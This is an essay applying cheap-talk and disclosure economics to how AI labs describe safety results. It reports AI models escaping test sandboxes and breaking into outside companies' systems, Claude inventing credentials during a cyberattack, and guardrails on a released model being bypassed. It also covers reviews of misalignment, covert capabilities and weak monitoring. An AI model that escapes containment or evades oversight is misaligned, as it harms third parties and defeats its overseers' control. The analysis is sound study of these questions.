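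Suppose a lab has tested whether its model can carry out serious cyberattacks. It always wants investors to think the model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless, so neither would believe it in private. With investors, the truth gain is +3 if the model is powerful and −1 if it is weak (hype has some value, but investors eventually find out). With regulators, it is −1 if the model is powerful and +3 if it is weak. In public the sum is +2 either way, so the lab has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. It depends on how large the temptations are. If the truth gain with regulators from admitting to a powerful model were −4 instead of −1, the sum would be −1, and nobody could rely on the announcement.

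Adding a second audience can also make a speaker's statement uninformative. Suppose a lab would be frank with a government testing institute in private, where its truth gain is +1 whatever the result. Investors would punish it for a serious failure, so its truth gain with them is −3 if the failure is serious and +3 if it is minor. When the lab addresses both audiences publicly, its total truth gain for a serious failure is −2, and its statement becomes uninformative. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion* and compare it to summit meetings, where public statements may be mere posturing even if the leaders talk honestly in private. An uninformative press release is therefore little evidence that a lab has told regulators equally little.

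In *one-sided discipline*, a speaker who would be honest with only one of two audiences in private is honest with both in public, because that one audience is also listening. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that speaks to the capital market and to a rival considering entering its business. The firm would always try to scare off the rival, so the rival would learn nothing in private. If the firm cares more about raising money than about deterring the rival, its public statements are credible to both. If it cares more about deterring the rival, the capital market loses the honest information it would have heard in private. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein had analysed the same two audiences in 1988, but with costly signals.

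The same logic applies to finer-grained messages. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of the theory and experiments, describe work by Goltsman and Pavlov in which public communication depends on the average of the speaker's biases towards its two audiences. A lab with a bias of 0.2 upwards towards investors and 0.2 downwards towards regulators could send each of them only two distinguishable messages in private, but it could report t exactly in public because the biases cancel.

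A speaker who could be credible may still prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee will stay as long as their own chance looks good enough, so the boss keeps both by remaining "inscrutable". If investors are still funding a lab and regulators have not yet acted, the lab has a similar reason to keep quiet about an ambiguous test, however it privately reads the result.

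### Reputation

The models so far assume that the speaker talks only once. But labs comment on safety results year after year, and audiences remember what they said. This repetition should make labs more honest, and to some extent it does, but two well-known models show how it can go wrong.

In Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend, with the same aims, or an enemy, with opposite ones. An enemy can gain by telling the truth for a while to build trust, then lying when enough is at stake. If enemies lied half the time about small matters, three true statements in a row would multiply the odds that the adviser was a friend by eight. But if enemies always tell the truth about small matters, those statements don't change the odds. So a lab's candour about minor failures is weaker evidence than it seems of how it would describe a failure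 that threatened a launch.

In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris models an honest adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants. The listener suspects a bias in one direction, so the adviser has a reason to avoid saying what a biased adviser would say, even when it is true, in order to be believed later.

Concern for its reputation can tempt an honest lab to misreport good news. In a simple example, a regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to be honest or biased towards reassurance, and that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A biased lab always says "safe", while an honest lab says it only when it is true. Hearing "safe" lowers the regulator's probability that the lab is honest from 50% to 33%, and hearing "dangerous" raises it to 100%. An honest lab therefore loses credibility by reporting good news. If next year's decision matters much more than this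 year's, the lab may say "dangerous" even when the model is safe. Once the regulator expects this, "dangerous" becomes less informative too. Morris proved that when the adviser cares enough about reputation, the first round of advice conveys no information.

Which way a lab shades its public reading depends on what the audience suspects. A lab with a reputation for playing down risks has a reason to sound more worried than it is, while a lab accused of scaremongering, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing, has a reason to tone down a warning it believes. In both cases the honest lab's public reading differs from its private belief, so it counts as strategic, even though the lab only wants to be believed when it matters.

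Concern for reputation can also produce false agreement. Krishna and Morgan mention a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which experts care only about being proved right. When they speak one after another, later experts may ignore their own information and agree with earlier ones. If one lab calls a test failure an artefact and two others say the same within a week, all three statements may reflect only the first lab's opinion.

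### What people do in experiments

People behave more honestly in the laboratory than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a 2003 working paper published in 2006, Cai and Wang tested the Crawford–Sobel model on subjects who were mostly UCLA undergraduates. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the secret number, and senders earned most when it exceeded that number by a known bias. No two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

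Cai and Wang measured how closely the messages followed the secret numbers, and how closely the actions did, by their correlation (1 is a perfect match in this game and 0 is no relation):

| Bias | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Number and action: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
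| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Communication got worse as the bias grew, which supports Crawford and Sobel's main conclusion. But except at the smallest bias, the messages revealed more of the truth than the most informative equilibrium allows. At a bias of 4, which is half the range of the numbers, messages should be worthless in theory. The actual correlation was 0.39, and it did not clearly move towards zero over 31 rounds of practice.

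The receivers didn't benefit from this honesty because they trusted the senders too much. At the largest bias, they earned 65.8 points on average, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. When the message was "5" in that condition, the secret number averaged only 3.25. Senders exaggerated, but by less than the full bias, and a receiver who subtracted the right amount could have learned something from them.

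Cai and Wang attribute the pattern to differences in sophistication. Some senders tell the truth, others exaggerate because they assume receivers will believe them, and others exaggerate further because they expect receivers to discount their claims. This classification and a matching one for receivers fitted about three quarters of the subjects. An alternative explanation is that people dislike lying. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which senders are more averse to bigger lies. In the model, all senders exaggerate, sophisticated receivers correct for the exaggeration and learn the truth, and naive receivers are misled.

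Later experiments mostly agree. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of them and finds that they support the prediction about bias but give little or no support to the prediction about intervals. Senders tend to add something to the true number. For labs, this suggests that the exact cutoffs in the earlier examples deserve little weight, but that the theory's prediction about the direction of each lab's exaggeration mostly stands.

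Blume and colleagues also report an experiment by Minozzi and Woon that is closer to the position of rival labs. Two senders spoke at once to one receiver, and each sender's bias was private. Both senders exaggerated consistently, and they exaggerated more in later rounds. Receivers did well by averaging the two messages. The gap between the senders' statements grew even though both senders knew the facts throughout and their disagreement about them did not grow. The survey also covers an experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, in which adding a second audience made speakers more honest or less honest in the cases where Farrell and Gibbons said it would.

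In a study by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, which the same survey covers, players who knew the truth often lied when they could send only precise messages, claiming that an intermediate situation was the best one. When they could also send vague messages, they used those in the intermediate situation instead, and their audience failed to work out what the vagueness implied. The vagueness of a phrase such as "very low, but not fully negligible" may also be informative, if readers know when the lab would have chosen something plainer.

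It's hard to say how far any of this applies to companies. A student in an experiment decides alone in a minute or two, while lawyers and press officers review an AI lab's statement, and they may feel less discomfort about a misleading emphasis than its author would. On the other hand, many of the lab's researchers would notice a false statement and object.

### When the listener does not know the bias

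The calculations with Lab C and Lab D assume that the audience knows which way each lab leans and by how much. For real labs, this is the assumption that fails most badly. People who follow the industry closely disagree even about the sign of b, since some think a safety warning helps a lab by bringing rules that burden its rivals and others think it hurts the lab by frightening customers.

Suppose a listener thinks a lab is equally likely to be like Lab C or like Lab D, and the lab sends its top message, "high", choosing its message as it would if the listener knew which type it was. The listener would estimate the risk at 0.73 if they knew the lab was like Lab C, and at 0.93 if they knew it was like Lab D. Lab C says "high" four times as often as Lab D does, so the message also raises the listener's probability that the lab leans towards alarm from 50% to 80%. Weighting the two estimates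 by these probabilities gives a risk of 0.77. A listener who began with a different view of the lab would reach a different estimate from the same message.

The basic model also assumes that the lab knows t, that the lab and its audience share a prior, and that both understand the messages in the same way. These assumptions often fail for labs. For instance, there is no settled convention for what "concerning" means in a safety report. Each failure adds another reason two statements might differ. If Lab C says "high" and Lab D says "low", an outsider who knows both labs' biases can work out that they may agree. Without that knowledge, the outsider has to infer two beliefs and two biases from two statements, and many combinations will fit.

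More statements of the same kind won't necessarily help, because a lab's bias can change with its circumstances. Establishing either the belief or the bias independently would help, for example through a claim that others can check or a decision that would be foolish for a lab that didn't believe what it said.

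## The dispute over whether labs' warnings and reassurances serve their interests

Arguments about whether a lab is biased toward warning or reassurance mostly concern what it gains from a statement, which is easier to establish than whether its leaders believe the statement.

### What a lab could gain from alarm

The regulatory capture argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose certifying a model costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion in August 2026, but half the revenue of a startup that takes in $40 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that the big labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

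David Sacks aimed his October 2025 accusation at Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A month later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to target about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work (Smith, 2025, *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him and using dubious studies to get rid of open-source models. Anthropic had also admitted that Claude sometimes invented credentials during the attack. A company that only wanted to frighten people could have left that out, although a small admission also makes a frightening report more believable.

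Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training. An exempt startup has no compliance costs, so the capture argument fails for that startup. The argument still applies to a rival just above the threshold and to a large developer of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

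Amodei has also faced nearly the opposite complaint. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called the remedies Amodei proposed that September "relatively toothless". If critics can call strict proposals capture and mild ones a smokescreen, they can call almost any proposal strategic, so the accusation is little evidence of what Amodei believes.

A second argument is that calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle office email. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy* (2026) quotes an article in which the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar complaint about an Anthropic report on AI that designs its own successors. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrows the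 term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. But Seymour doesn't doubt that the employees who issue these warnings believe them, and Serazio thinks the warnings help sales whether or not anyone intends it. Both could be right about the warnings' effect, and Albergotti could also be right that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it".

Investors' reactions give this argument some support. In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock listing, Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts whether this mattered. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings helped, if anything, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. The investor Paul Kedrosky said others feared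 the warnings could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company.

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far more worried about an ordinary operational or security failure than about the end of humanity. He cited CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. A lab trying to please investors like Malek would therefore talk freely about distant catastrophe and say as little as possible about recent security breaches. The labs have not entirely behaved this way, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

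Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the distraction argument to the Associated Press (carried by ABC News), saying that talk of extinction pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as AI in weapons that kill people. Marx (2026) makes a similar case about environmental damage in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. They may well be right about where attention goes, but a sincere warning can also crowd out other dangers, so the argument is little evidence of what the speaker privately believes. It also fits some warnings badly, because cyberattacks are both a present harm and one of the dangers that Amodei stresses most.

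### What a lab could gain from calm

Reassurance can be at least as profitable as warning. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Chinese open models "excellent" and opposed a ban on them, according to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Nvidia would also lose sales if the government accepted Amodei's view that American companies shouldn't sell powerful chips to China.

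Meta earns its money mainly from advertising in its apps, so it can afford to give models away, and free models push down the prices its rivals charge. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that called concentrated control the biggest risk of AI. Meta announced a new open model the same day, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. 404 Media described the essay as a defence against the backlash to AI and to Meta's own practices. A policy lawyer at the campaign group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open models, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

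Any lab, open or closed, has a financial reason to avoid delay. Sacks warned that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. If a new model would bring in $12 billion a year, a 30-day wait would cost about $1 billion in sales. Liability also gives labs a reason not to write that a test failure shows a real danger, because doing so would make it harder to tell a court later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

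A lab can benefit from warning about AI in general while also reassuring people about its own product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. In June it released Fable, a version with guardrails, and someone soon found a way around them. The government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, which in practice meant withdrawing the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any such workaround. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the resulting export controls kept Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks.

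In this case, the lab that critics accuse of scaremongering gave the reassuring reading of a result, and it has an obvious interest in selling Fable. The reading may also have been correct. Outsiders could test the claim by checking whether other models find the same flaws, so it is more useful than a general assurance.

The people who accuse labs of strategy have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Albergotti called his position "convenient" for some of Anthropic's competitors. LeCun worked for the leading American developer of open models when he attacked Anthropic's report, and he now runs an AI company. Altman has dismissed a rival's warnings as "fear-based marketing". Like the labs' warnings, these accusations are easy to make whether or not they are true. An accuser with a stake can still be right, but a listener who discounts a lab's warning because of what the lab sells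 should discount the accusation similarly.

### Alexander's case against the "corporate plot"

Alexander considers the capture, hype and distraction stories and declares them all "clearly false", on three grounds.

The first is that experts with no stake in the labs are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, and employees who kept warning people after they left labs.

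This is good evidence that the labs didn't invent the fear to sell products. If half the researchers in a field hold a view, a lab leader needs no special motive to hold it too. But the survey answers would have been the same whether or not Amodei meant what he said, and a cynical leader looking for a useful warning would choose one that many experts already supported. The former employees aren't fully independent witnesses, since some of them may have picked up their views inside the labs.

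Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in tech, so he can't have been promoting a stock listing thirteen years away. A statement made before the incentive existed is among the best evidence of sincerity available to an outsider, because people who were truly worried would be much more likely to have made one than people who later found worry profitable.

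Amodei's remarks from 2017 are somewhat weaker evidence. Then at OpenAI, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide. But Jacobin points out that fear of AI had helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015, so an employee who voiced it was also explaining why the organisation should exist. Alexander offers better evidence, from the same year, that Amodei's concern was a nuisance to the business. An adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of labs to avoid such a race, and the adviser recalled that OpenAI's president kept asking how the company could raise more money.

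Even perfect evidence of what a lab's leader has long believed would not settle how the lab describes a new result. Suppose an outsider is 90% sure that the leader sincerely fears AI. Suppose also that, with a launch at stake, sincerely fearful leaders play down a bad test 40% of the time and indifferent ones 80% of the time. The chance that this leader plays the test down is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 44%. A diary that removed all doubt about the fear would lower that chance only to 40%. The 2013 debate is strong evidence about whether Amodei fears superintelligence, but it is very weak evidence about whether Anthropic described the Fable incident candidly.

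The third ground, that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", has some merit. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", and the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which feeds opposition to new data centres. Anthropic had also called Mythos too dangerous for the public, so it was badly placed to object when officials treated its successor as dangerous.

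Yet Singh thought the warnings were good publicity before a listing, and Anthropic had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May. Whether raising alarm is foolish depends on which audience matters most and how soon each one reacts. Companies also sometimes adopt foolish plans because they misjudge the downsides. Alexander's argument doesn't refute the more moderate version of the hype argument, because it only rules out a deliberate scheme, and Serazio and Seymour don't claim there was one.

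### The essays of July 2026

Within two weeks in July 2026, four chief executives each set out a view of AI's dangers that suited their own company. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* calls these views "competing theories of danger".

| | Main concern | Proposed remedy | Company's main business in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Frontier models that nobody independent has tested | A standards body that the labs pay for and the government oversees | Closed frontier models |
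| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | A few providers controlling the technology | Support for open weights | Chips |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Authoritarian states overtaking the US, then misuse and misalignment | Chip controls, limits on copying models, mandatory tests | Closed frontier models |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence in the hands of a few institutions | Broad access | Consumer apps that use its own models |

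Hassabis based his plan on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, and the tests could later become compulsory. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an analyst who called this a "self-serving roadmap". It also reports that FINRA labelled no firms as high-risk in the first year after it gained the power to do so, while a consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Sacks, who had attacked Anthropic for seeking regulatory capture, said the idea had merit, although a regulator that depends on the largest labs for money would seem unusually easy to capture.

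Amodei wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China and on *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Both would slow the Chinese labs whose cheap open models threaten Anthropic's prices. But in the statement Anthropic published, he opposed the measure that would have helped his company most directly, a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. He wrote that it would protect US AI companies from competition but do nothing about his main fears. This is some evidence that he was sincere, though he may also have judged that a ban was unpopular and would not last. Zuckerberg, whose company had struggled to keep up with rivals that sell closed models, defended distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

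Each side's position fit its commercial interests, but there was also a real disagreement about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter Huang promoted, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models create single points of failure. It accepted that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Amodei replied that in biology the attacker may have a large advantage, since a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus while a defence takes years. Zuckerberg partly agreed. He thought broad access could deal with cybersecurity but wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on biological risks, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Research could narrow this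 disagreement whatever each side's motives.

The response to Huang's letter is a rough test of how well business interests predict what a lab says. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on selling access to closed models, so on the simplest theory all three should have refused to sign. Google and OpenAI signed, and only Anthropic declined. A defender of the theory could reply that signing requires little of a lab and wins goodwill from developers and the White House. But the same defender could have explained a refusal by the closed business model, so the labs' choices don't support the theory.

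### When the belief came first

What people say may also match what they sell because they built or joined businesses that suited what they already believed. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it first may well found a company like Anthropic, which then profits from policies its founder would have supported anyway. The match would be about equally probable if the business had shaped the founder's statements instead, so it does little to distinguish the two explanations. Whether the founder held these views before starting the company is more informative.

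The 2013 debate shows that Amodei's belief came first. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis likewise writes that he has spent his life working towards AI as capable as the brain out of a deep conviction that it would be beneficial if built responsibly. This is his own account, in an essay meant to influence policy, so it carries less weight than an old transcript.

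This explanation works less well for Huang and Zuckerberg, whose companies were selling chips and advertising long before the debate over open-weight models. Zuckerberg's emphasis has also shifted. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a hint that the company might retreat from openness. A year later, Zuckerberg rejected the idea that safety requires an "extreme concentration of power" (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*).

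The statements don't contradict each other, but between them several labs' models, including Meta's, had hacked into other companies, which one might expect to make him more cautious. That makes commercial interest a more plausible explanation of the change. The change could also be sincere, because a Chinese lab had by then announced an open model close to the frontier, and holding back American models prevents less harm once everyone can use a comparable one.

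A lab that starts from a sincere belief can still act on commercial motives later. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. He has some sympathy with the cynics, and asks why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous released Fable at all. He answers that Anthropic's actions make ordinary economic sense, and that the company is distinctive in how it justifies them.

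If a lab's leaders are convinced that the world is safer with them in front, then revenue, market share and influence in Washington all become means of protecting the world. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares a plan Alexander defends, in which careful companies build dangerous AI quickly to gain time for safety work, with an openly domineering call for American technological supremacy. Buterin finds the tone very different and the plan "basically the exact same thing". (Whether a worried lab should stop building altogether is a separate argument.)

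A lab leader who fears AI and believes that a reckless rival is three months behind has a moral reason to play down a safety test failure that would delay the lab by four months. In cheap talk models, the leader's fear helps create the sender's bias. An outsider who establishes that the fear is real learns something about the leader's private belief, but may also have to allow for a larger bias.

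## Statements that can be checked or punished

When a lab calls a test result reassuring, outsiders can check that opinion against the transcripts if the lab publishes them. Economists call this *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Under ideal conditions, the sender gains nothing by withholding it.

### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved in 1981 that sellers can't hide bad news by staying silent if customers know they have the information and can check whatever they disclose. Suppose everyone knows that a lab has run a sabotage test on its new model, and that the failure rate is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. The lab wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible. If it stayed silent whatever the result, the regulator would guess the average, 30%, so a lab with a result of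 10% or 20% would do better to publish. Silence would then mean 30%, 40% or 50%, which average 40%, so a lab with 30% would publish too. That would raise the average for silence to 45%, and a lab with 40% would publish. A lab with 50% would gain nothing by publishing, but its silence would reveal the result anyway.

This *unravelling* works even if the lab is dishonest and no law forces it to publish, but the audience must be suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and senders withheld poor results. The audience must also know what the lab wants it to think. If a silent lab might prefer to look powerful, a regulator can't tell whether the lab is hiding a frightening result or a dull one.

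Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling stops when the audience isn't sure the sender has any evidence. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 75% chance that the lab ran the test. A lab with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one that has no result. In equilibrium, labs with results of 40% or 50% say nothing. The regulator's estimate after silence is (0.25 × 30 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.15 × 50) / 0.55, or about 38%, so a lab with a result of 40% does better by staying silent than by disclosing it.

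| Regulator's probability that the lab has a result | Results a lab would hide | Regulator's estimate after silence | Chance that a silent lab is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 46% | 79% |
| 75% | 40% and 50% | 38% | 55% |
| 25% | 40% and 50% | 32% | 12% |

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling also stops if disclosure harms the discloser. Suppose the regulator knows that the lab ran the test, but publishing would hurt the lab as much as a 12-point rise in the regulator's estimate, perhaps because rivals would learn from the details. Labs with 10% and 20% still publish. A lab with 30%, the average result, accepts looking worse than it is, because publishing would lower the regulator's estimate by only 10 points, from 40% to 30%.

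### The silent labs of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed none. Under the unravelling argument, their silence would have been strong evidence that they had had such failures too.

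Outsiders didn't know which labs had run comparable tests or searched the records afterwards. Even a lab that searches may miss incidents. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had said nothing about for about seven months because it didn't know about it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

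Disclosure also had downsides for OpenAI, and no law required it. California requires large developers to notify the state of certain critical safety incidents, but KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Still, the disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and someone else might have traced it to OpenAI.

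Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August for Meta and The Indian Express in September for Google. An outsider who had treated their silence as mildly bad news would have been right. But the confirmations don't show that either company was hiding something in July, because it's possible that neither knew yet. Silence would be much more informative if labs had to announce each test in advance and say when they had finished checking the logs.

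### What METR could and could not check

A lab that fears helping its rivals can show its evidence to an outsider in confidence. Anthropic has done this with METR, the group that reviewed its 2025 sabotage report.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate most of the remaining harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw the internal version of the report and nothing else, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed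 none of its conclusions during the company's review.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

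The complaint about methods matters most. If an assessment would probably result in a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or moderate, that rating should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. METR's different grounds also imply a different forecast. If a model is safe because its training worked, there is at least some reason to expect its more capable successor to be safe too, but there is little reason to expect this if the model is safe because it can't do much harm.

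METR had much fuller access for its next review, which covered the section on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and added that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and expected the company to revise the public text.

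METR had fuller access, but the public did not see all the evidence METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is an example of the costly disclosure in Verrecchia's model. A confidential reviewer partly solves the problem, because METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

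An outside check like this can establish whether the evidence supports a claim and whether the unpublished evidence is better or worse than the published evidence, but not what the claim's author believed. One Anthropic leader might think the risk is low because Claude is well aligned, while another might privately share METR's doubts about alignment and think the risk is low only because Claude isn't capable enough yet. Both could make the same statement that the risk is low, and an outsider couldn't tell from METR's agreement which of them had written it.

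Comparing a lab's internal and public reports comes closer to revealing what it privately believes. If the lab sounded much more alarmed internally, that would be good evidence that its public reading was strategic. METR's remark about the withheld examples is slight evidence of this, although a company can have security reasons for leaving out examples of weak monitoring. An internal report is also not quite private if its authors expect METR to read it.

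The August report also contained unflattering admissions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on it, lists one case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and another in which a production run included training on misaligned behaviour. He considers these alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose, and presumes that it left out nothing worse. That is reasonable, but readers can't be sure, because in Dye's model a lab that publishes moderately bad results may still hide the worst ones.

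Checking works best on records and numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A reviewer can verify that a model sabotaged 12 runs out of 100, but deciding whether the overall risk is "low" takes judgement, even after seeing all the evidence.

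### Penalties for false statements

Three American laws can punish a lab for what it says about safety, and they treat an honest mistake differently.

| | California's SB 53 | Securities Act, section 11 | FTC Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Claims about catastrophic risk and how the lab manages it | The registration statement for a share offering | Deceptive claims in commerce |
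| Does sincerity protect the speaker? | Only if the statement was also reasonable | Often, if the statement is an opinion | No |
| Who brings the case | State attorney general | Buyers of the shares | Federal Trade Commission |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Investors' losses, up to the offering price | An order, with fines for breaking it |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make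 a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

The law exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith depends on what the developer believed, and reasonableness depends on how well the evidence supported that belief. A strategic reading that contradicts the lab's private belief is not in good faith. A statement based on a motivated belief is sincere, so it may be in good faith but unreasonable. An honest reading by a lab with unusual priors should meet both conditions if its reasoning holds up.

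Anthropic's letter to Congress about its break-ins shows how hard such cases would be. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a critic who says the company blamed the misconfigured test, said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later retracted this account. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. Even if the letter fell under SB 53, a prosecutor would have to show that the original interpretation was materially misleading, and the company would answer that it had read ambiguous transcripts in good faith. The retraction is equally consistent with an honest correction and a failed attempt at reassurance.

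The maximum fine of $1 million is also small. Anthropic was taking in $65 billion a year by August 2026, so the fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. A lawsuit would harm the company more, through bad publicity and the release of internal documents, but a lab can avoid most of that danger by being vague, because a statement like "very low, but not fully negligible" is difficult to prove false.

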